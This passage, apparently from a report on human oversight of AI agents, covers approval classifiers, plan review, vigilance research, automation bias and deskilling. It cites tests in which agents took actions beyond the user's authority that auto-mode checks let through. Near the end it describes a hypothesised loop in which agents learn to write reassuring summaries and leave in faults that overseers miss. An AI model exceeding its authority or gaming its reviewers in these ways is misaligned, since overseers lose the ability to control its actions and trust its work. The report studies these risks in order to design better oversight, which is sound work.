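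For the manufacturer, the study's most important gap is that it tested people and the classifier separately. It did not test a person who sees only the few actions that an automatic check has flagged as doubtful. Such a reviewer would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would deserve attention, so 13.6% may be much too pessimistic. It could also be about right if reviewers assume that the software has already dealt with anything dangerous.

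Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the results, because examining two such changes a week is a very different task from clicking through hundreds of prompts. By November 2026, auto mode had become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The advice is now easier to overlook because developers have to deliberately choose careful manual review.

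Automatic checks are weak at catching actions that are harmful only because nobody authorised them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. A request might ask the agent to clean up old files without saying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never examined. Of the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

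Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the test, reports that the narrowest actions were the hardest to catch. The miss rate was 94% when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it covered the widest range. A purchasing agent that overpays one supplier may likewise look less suspicious than one that changes a hundred orders at once.

The 81% and the 11% are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, while Anthropic's experiment used obvious ones. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues published in April. Its miss rate on one set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that doesn't show whether it now handles unclear permission any better. In most of the misses that Anthropic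 examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent.

Consent is even harder to trace when agents delegate to one another. In Claude Code, the delegating agent's instruction reaches the receiving agent as if a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier both when an agent delegates a task and when the result comes back. The manufacturer could record what a person authorised, attach that record to every task, and have its automatic check compare each action with the record rather than with the last agent's message.

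### Approving the plan

The difference between rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of prompts suggests that people read plans and form an opinion about them. It doesn't prove that they catch more faults in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted. A plan shows what the steps are for, and changing it takes little effort because the agent hasn't started the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin their oversight while configuring an agent and planning its work.

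*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 56 of the runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop. Task contracts, which fix the goal, limits and authority before work begins, could have addressed 67% of the failures, compared with 33% for human review. An AI model made these judgments by reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The runs covered only research questions and programming tasks, and none harmed an outside system.

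Experienced users seem to want something between constant prompts and a single approval at the start. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Approving a plan can't catch problems that arise later. An overseer may approve a sensible plan to buy 400 pumps from three suppliers, and one of them may then send a forged invoice. The approved plan therefore needs limits that software can enforce, such as a total budget, a list of permitted suppliers and an expiry date. The agent must get a new decision before it exceeds them. The pump plan might authorise the orders but require separate approval for the first payment to each supplier.

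People can also approve a plan because it looks competent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work. Participants readily noticed faults that caused visible failures, but often missed silent ones and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. An overseer at the manufacturer would probably do better with a specific question, such as which document shows that the supplier's safety certificate will still be valid on the delivery date.

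### What each gain in reliability costs

More review should produce fewer errors, but the price depends on how well the company chooses what to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of people and agents working together as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on cases that go to a person. If a company accepts 70% of cases unreviewed and the agent gets 80% of them right, while reviewers get 95% of the others right, the overall reliability is 84.5%.

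Chatrath and colleagues applied this to an audit of hospital records, with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. An agent had to decide, for example, whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state how confident it was. The policy sent the less confident answers to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

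These figures depend on how good the clinicians are, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. If h is lower than the agent's own success rate on the same cases, sending those cases to a person makes the results worse. Reviewers may also do worse than usual on the cases they receive, because those tend to be difficult. Chatrath and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest h at which the system would still meet its target, so that a company knows how well its reviewers must perform. The basic formula also treats all errors alike, although their framework allows a separate limit on severe losses. The manufacturer would need such a limit, because a forged invoice for €200,000 matters more than a duplicate order for gloves.

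### Dividing the overseers' time

Suppose the manufacturer ranks its outside actions by risk, using an automatic score based on the criteria above. If the riskiest 10% wait for approval, the overseers receive 72 requests an hour. Keeping their workload at 70% leaves time for 40 more reviews, enough to sample about 6% of the remaining 648 actions.

The agents take about 11.5 harmful actions in an eight-hour shift. The number that approvals stop depends on how many score in the riskiest tenth and how many of those the overseers recognise. The table uses the testers' 13.6% as a pessimistic case.

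| Harmful actions that the score places in the riskiest tenth | Stopped per shift if overseers recognise 13.6% | Stopped if they recognise 50% | Stopped if they recognise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 4.6 | 8.3 |

Human review accomplishes little unless the score selects the right actions and overseers consider them carefully instead of approving by habit. The manufacturer should measure both before it pays to improve either.

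Sampling catches few harmful actions directly. If the score places 80% of harmful actions in the riskiest tenth, about 2.3 a shift fall outside it. The sample would include one of these roughly every seven shifts, after the action had already gone ahead. Sampling is mainly useful for checking the score. Over five shifts the overseers sample 1,600 actions, which should include about three harmful ones if the score is no better than chance, and fewer than one if it works as well as the company hopes. The check only works if the overseers recognise harmful actions.

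When approvals and reviews of sampled actions compete for the overseers' time, approvals have to come first because an agent is waiting for each one. The company should still sample actions from every hour of the shift, including the busiest, and let the overseers review them later if necessary. Otherwise it would sample mainly quiet periods and learn little about what the agents do during a surge. Reading plans also takes up the overseers' time, and a plan that needs ten minutes displaces about 13 ordinary reviews.

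## Watching for rare faults over long periods

The estimates so far assume that the manufacturer's overseers work as well at the end of a shift as at the start. Experiments since the 1940s suggest they may not. People watching for signals often begin to miss more of them within half an hour, an effect called the vigilance decrement. When signals are rare, people also miss a larger share of them from the outset.

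### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the resulting test, which Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip, so about one movement in 100 was a signal. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

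*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, participants performed worse overall because they also had to wait for a telephone message, but they improved sharply after an hour, when a caller urged them to try harder. Warning participants to be especially alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a "danger zone" had no effect.

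Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies and found that the loss was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was small for static signals, such as a spot of light, and larger when people had to follow something that moved or changed, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Many of the studies averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the fall.

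### Missing a fault or hesitating to report it

A watcher who reports fewer faults may have become worse at telling them from normal events or more reluctant to report them. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to watchkeeping to separate these possibilities, using counts of false alarms as well as correct detections.

Suppose a number could express how suspicious each order looks to an overseer at the manufacturer. Genuine orders score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer reports any order that scores above 1.5, a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 2. The overseer reports 69% of the harmful orders and 6.7% of the genuine ones.

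An hour later, the overseer catches only 60% of the harmful orders. Either of two changes could explain this:

| | Standard deviation | Criterion | Harmful orders reported | Genuine orders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| After a loss of sensitivity (d′ falls to 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 23% |
| After growing more reluctant | 1 | 1.75 | 60% | 4.0% |

If the overseer's impressions have become less reliable, a rest or a slower flow of orders may help. If the overseer has instead become more reluctant to hold orders, they have let through some that looked odd, so the company should make it easier to report a doubt. At 112 reviews an hour, an overseer who moved the criterion back from 1.75 to 1.5 would hold about three more genuine orders an hour.

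Growing reluctance to report signals may be a reasonable adjustment. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that an analysis of 30 studies strongly supported this account. If one agent action in 500 is harmful, overseers will learn that most of their suspicions are wrong.

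In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a watcher has become less sensitive to faults or more reluctant to raise alarms. *Beyond detection rate* explains that if a watcher raises almost no false alarms at the start, that number can barely fall, so growing reluctance looks like a loss of sensitivity. In Anthropic's approval study, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but without knowing how many harmless ones they blocked, we can't tell whether they had become worse at noticing danger or less willing to object to it.

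### Speed and memory

In a 1979 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone within a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Correct detections and false alarms both fell in all four groups, a sign that people grew more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only among people who had to compare from memory at the faster rate.

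In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread. The average loss was 0.71, measured relative to the variability in people's scores. Higher speed increased the loss in some kinds of task but not in others. The task probably closest to reading agents' messages is comparing symbols, such as digits, from memory. The average loss in that task was 0.76 at high speed and 0.78 at low speed, but these figures come from only eight conditions.

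If an agent orders the same 400 pumps twice, an hour apart, the person monitoring it has to remember the first order to notice the duplicate. Showing both orders side by side removes the need to remember, whether or not the agents slow down.

### Why attention fades

One explanation for why people get worse at watching over time is that it uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Harder tasks have often produced steeper declines, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Another explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Supporters of this view cite experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and in which they reported more stray thoughts as time went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews both explanations and some attempts to reconcile them.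 In one, people's mental capacity stays constant but they gradually lose control over how they direct it. In another, they keep weighing the task against more rewarding things they could be doing.

Each of these explanations may be right for different kinds of work. One study found a marked decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, although other studies have not always reproduced this result.

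Researchers have made more progress on what changes during a watch than on why. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) looked for changes in sensitivity, changes in criterion, and lapses, which are moments when a person isn't attending at all. They varied how obvious the signal was and plotted how often people reported it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and growing reluctance to report a signal shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower its top, because people then miss even the most obvious signals. Among 99 young adults, all three changes appeared between the start and the end of the watch.

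Later work supports two of the three explanations, reluctance and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and pointed to both. An online replication by Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of reluctance and very little evidence of lost sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to reluctance and lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss losses of sensitivity in every kind of watch, and want researchers to use better methods to repeat the older comparisons of tasks.

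If lapses in attention matter this much, making faults easier to see will only partly help, because an overseer whose mind has wandered can miss a bright red warning that disappears after five seconds.

### Why people miss rare faults from the start

People also miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

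*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects in each image. Similarly, an overseer who has approved 200 sound invoices may stop opening the attachments.

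Sending the riskiest actions to overseers also helps. If the manufacturer's risk score places 80% of harmful actions in the riskiest tenth, about one approval request in 60 is harmful, compared with one action in 500 overall. But that is still only 1.6%, which is close to how often targets appeared when Wolfe's participants missed 30% of them.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for finding rare targets helped, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Paying overseers a bonus for each forged invoice they catch might therefore make them somewhat more careful, though it could also encourage them to hold too many genuine invoices.

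### How closely the experiments match agent oversight

Overseers who watch orders scroll past are much like Mackworth's participants, since events arrive at their own pace and soon disappear. Overseers who approve orders are more like radiologists or baggage screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes classic watchkeeping experiments, which use brief signals, from medical image reading, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay visible. The manufacturer could therefore avoid part of the problem by keeping every doubtful action on the screen until someone deals with it, although the low-prevalence effect would remain.

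Most of the experiments used simple sights and sounds, whereas overseers have to interpret text and numbers. The closest match is probably *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. They told participants to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers and showed them four new server readings every 1.5 seconds. Participants had to judge whether the readings, taken together, indicated malicious activity. The analysis covered 180 people. Over 12 minutes, the share of malicious readings that participants reported fell by about one percentage point, which is compatible with no change. The estimated share of time spent in lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became slightly better at judging the numbers.

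This result is encouraging for work that requires judgment, but 12 minutes is a small part of a shift. One in five sets of readings was malicious, 100 times the rate of harmful actions at the manufacturer.

Evidence is mixed on whether people's performance declines over time when they watch several sources at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources in which performance barely declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal onward.

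Laboratory participants also have little to lose. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of breast screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal, in which readers' ability to detect cancer did not decline over time. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that detection declines largely because people are forced to do artificial, tedious tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

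Participants in laboratory studies usually know exactly what a signal looks like, but overseers have to recognise faults that nobody has described to them. Detection rates from the laboratory are therefore probably higher than overseers would achieve.

### Watch length, breaks and rotation

A reasonable limit for live watching is 20 to 30 minutes at a stretch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that at least half of the eventual loss of vigilance typically occurs within the first 15 minutes, so some decline is likely even within this limit. The case for such a limit is weaker for reviewing approval requests, because they stay on the screen.

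Breaks can be much shorter than Mackworth's half-hour. In an early experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested what people should do during a break. In the experiment, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of a screen. After nearly two minutes, some students rested for about the same time, some switched to watching for a letter, and the others kept watching for ovals. Then everyone watched for ovals again.

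Sensitivity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after a rest. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 without a break. This measure can also fall when people become more reluctant to respond, but the groups ranked in the same order on reaction time. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after a rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 without a break.

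The differences are small and the whole test took minutes, but the result suggests that rotating an overseer from watching payments to watching supplier messages doesn't provide a rest. Rotating between watching and a different kind of work, such as telephoning suppliers, seems more promising, but this experiment didn't test it.

Helton and Russell also point out that a break of unknown length can become another period of watching, because people keep waiting for it to end. The students who rested in their study saw a countdown to the end of the break. The spare time that the 70% workload ceiling leaves between requests doesn't count as rest, because the next request could arrive at any moment.

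Scheduled breaks reduce capacity. If each of the manufacturer's two overseers rests for five minutes in every half-hour, the pair can review about 93 actions an hour instead of 112. They would have to take turns, and while one rested, the 72 approval requests an hour would take up 90% of the other's time. The company needs a third trained person to cover breaks, or it has to slow the agents while one overseer is away.

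### Active work instead of passive watching

If boredom is part of the problem, overseers should do better when their work is more engaging. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more engaging or varied tasks improved performance, and another in which people benefited from controlling the pace.

The extra activity should be part of the oversight. Mackworth's participants did worse while they waited for a telephone message, so answering unrelated emails during a watch would probably do harm. An overseer could instead choose an order every few minutes, open the supplier's original documents, and check the certificate, price and delivery date against what the agents wrote. This is slower than glancing at a stream of orders, but the overseer sets the pace and has a specific question to answer.

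The work can also become too demanding. In experiments by Michel Loeb and colleagues, making a monitoring task more complex helped only up to a fairly low level of complexity. Beyond that, performance again declined over time. The experiments cited here don't show where that level lies for people overseeing AI agents, so a company would have to try different workloads and see how many faults people catch.

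### Artificial faults

Airport X-ray systems can insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage, so that screeners have something to find and learn whether they found it. The manufacturer could likewise put harmless copies of forged invoices into the approval queue. The main purpose would be to keep overseers searching, though such seeded faults can also be used to measure their catch rate.

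*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one.

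Adding a few artificial faults may not be enough. Seven an hour, added to the manufacturer's 72 approval requests, would take five minutes to review and make about one request in ten harmful or artificial. But untrained people can still miss 40% or more of targets at that rate. Copying the successful remedy would mean short sessions in which perhaps half of the invoices are forged and the overseer gets immediate feedback. Twenty such invoices would take one person 15 minutes, so the company could probably fit in a session at the start of a shift, but not every hour. It would have to measure how long the benefit lasts.

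The time reviewers spend on artificial faults could also be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A second independent review may therefore be the better choice for the manufacturer's largest payments, because doubling the review time costs little compared with paying a single forged invoice.

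## Keeping people checking agents that are usually right

The overseers of a purchasing agent that handles 499 actions out of 500 correctly have little reason to expect an error in the next one. Even when rested and alert, they may begin to check the agent too little (automation complacency) or accept its conclusions unchecked (automation bias). Both become more tempting as agents improve, so a company can weaken its oversight by improving its agents.

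### How steady performance reduces checking

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. In one, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability changed.

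*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a nearly identical experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The system caught 14 of them at its most reliable and nine at its least. The researchers told participants that the system was imperfect and that their job was to catch what it missed. People whose system varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the misses, while the detection rate of people whose system stayed constant remained low. Those whose system always missed seven malfunctions did no better than those whose system always missed two, which suggests that people stopped looking because the system was predictable. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the constant version improved but didn't catch up with the others.

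Complacency also depended on having other tasks. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. An overseer at the manufacturer who also answers suppliers' emails is therefore more vulnerable to complacency than one who only reviews orders.

Even the better system in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, which is far worse than the purchasing agents. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) came closer to real conditions by testing whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored worse as they gained experience with the system and when the display was harder to interpret. In two closely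 matching studies for a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored less well. One failure per person is a crude measure, but it resembles the overseers' situation better than several failures every ten minutes.

### Missing what the system misses

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other available information contradicts it.

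Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students who used it knew it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

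In Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

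The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, although the aid made them much worse at handling its failures. But the manufacturer's overseers are there mainly to catch what the agents and automatic checks get wrong. If the company measured only the share of orders that turn out well, it could conclude that its oversight was improving while the overseers caught fewer and fewer faults.

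The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it heavily even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive trust doesn't explain these results.

Where people direct their attention may explain this better. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. When a system works well, people can turn to other tasks without anything going wrong, which encourages them to do it again. By the time the system fails, they are no longer looking at the information that would reveal the failure. How much this happens depends on the person, the situation and the system.

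*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open the readings to verify each diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the study. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all of those readings followed the wrong diagnosis.

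But opening the right information didn't always help. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that some people noticed the contradiction and discounted it, while others looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. So a log showing that an overseer opened an invoice doesn't prove that the overseer compared its bank account number with the one on file.

### When checking less makes sense

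Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were calling people complacent without establishing how often those people should check. Someone with several duties has to divide their attention, and it can be rational to look less often at a system that rarely fails. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails, so a missed failure does not by itself show that they checked too little.

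A simple calculation shows why they have a point. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the chance that the check catches the harm, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an overseer's time costs the manufacturer €60 an hour, so that a 45-second review costs €0.75, and that overseers recognise half of the harmful actions they review. With one harmful action in 500, checking pays when the possible loss exceeds €750. If the agents improve to one harmful action in 5,000, that threshold rises to €7,500, and an overseer who stops checking €2,000 orders is being sensible.

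To tell whether people check automation less because they are complacent or because they are sensibly saving effort, researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task, by scoring each way of dividing attention. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so greater reliability didn't justify checking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation also monitored less efficiently than people in other conditions. Complacency should have made them less efficient over time, but they became more efficient, so the results give some support to both explanations.

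Skitka's results are harder to explain as a sensible use of effort. The students with the aid didn't steer significantly better than the others or report making less effort, so they seem to have gained very little by neglecting the gauges.

At the manufacturer, an overseer who saves effort sensibly will skip small reorders but still open the documents behind a first payment to a new bank account, and will check more closely after an agent starts making mistakes. A complacent overseer will check less even when the action is risky. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, which would help tell the two apart. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data in performance reviews, and that people could start treating the measure as a target.

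Skipping a check may also be rational for the overseer but wrong for the company. An overseer with a long queue saves time, while the company bears the loss if the unchecked invoice is forged. In that case the company should change the workload or the incentives, because telling overseers to be more careful does not remove their reason for skipping checks.

### Confident reviewers and silent faults

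In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people overseeing a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of the 36 participants six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic tests and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

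One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have exposed it.

Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and usable results, participants resolved the defect in 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far participants got.

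| What participants did in the 71 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. The largest drop-off came early, when people checked something but nothing relevant to the task, such as by asking the agent to "check" its own code. A company that counts its overseers' checks would therefore learn little about how good those checks are.

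Knowing the programming language seemed to help more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners in the language resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This suggests that the manufacturer should choose overseers who know purchasing well, even if they have rarely used agents.

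Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into making the correction. They also rated themselves as more thorough than usual on tasks where they caught the defect, so it may be worth asking overseers whether they think they rushed. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate a lapse, which is a reason to doubt products that promise to detect inattentive overseers from such signals.

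A visible failure may make people check better, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across all silent defects, participants resolved 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

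The agent in this study initially got four of every six tasks wrong, so participants can't have missed defects simply because it was usually right. They seem to have been reassured when the tests passed. One participant ran the tests and, when they passed, assumed the solution was correct. An overseer at the manufacturer could make the same mistake with a green tick beside an invoice. If the tick means only that the amount matches the order, the bank account could still be wrong.

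The 39% catch rate does not generalize. Catch rates varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants said they put in less effort because little was at stake.

### Losing the skill to judge

Overseers can also lose the knowledge they need to recognise a fault, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

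*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

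The Hospitalist reported that, once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, which makes it less likely that doctors kept unusually difficult cases for unaided examination. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season or the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Its search found no other direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against attributing the drop to AI alone.

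Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to point things out. That change in attention might be easier for a company to reverse, since a reminder might restore a habit but not lost knowledge.

AI may also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a prospective trial, says there is little evidence that AI either improves or erodes skills.

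Some skills may not be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer technology, so the old skill matters less. But the manufacturer still relies on people to catch its purchasing agents' mistakes, so its overseers need to stay good at judging suppliers and documents.

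Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other views and doubt what they are told. As these abilities weaken, people rely more on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do.

They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training may favour agents that write such summaries, which make the next review more superficial. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers treat approval as proof that the work was good. An agent might even learn which faults people tend to miss and leave those in its work.

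The evidence for this argument is uneven. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and much of the research on declining skills concerns people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. That research doesn't show that careful oversight also weakens skills. An overseer who opens the original documents and reaches a conclusion is practising judgment, so skill loss is more plausible among people who mostly click "approve".

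Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks for authorisation while a complicated plan is under way. Agents may also change faster than people can adapt. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is a prediction that no multi-year study has tested.

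The manufacturer can guard against the feedback loop without settling this debate. When it adjusts its agents, it should judge their past orders by what happened later, such as whether the goods arrived and whether anyone disputed the payment, and give little weight to an overseer's approval alone.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

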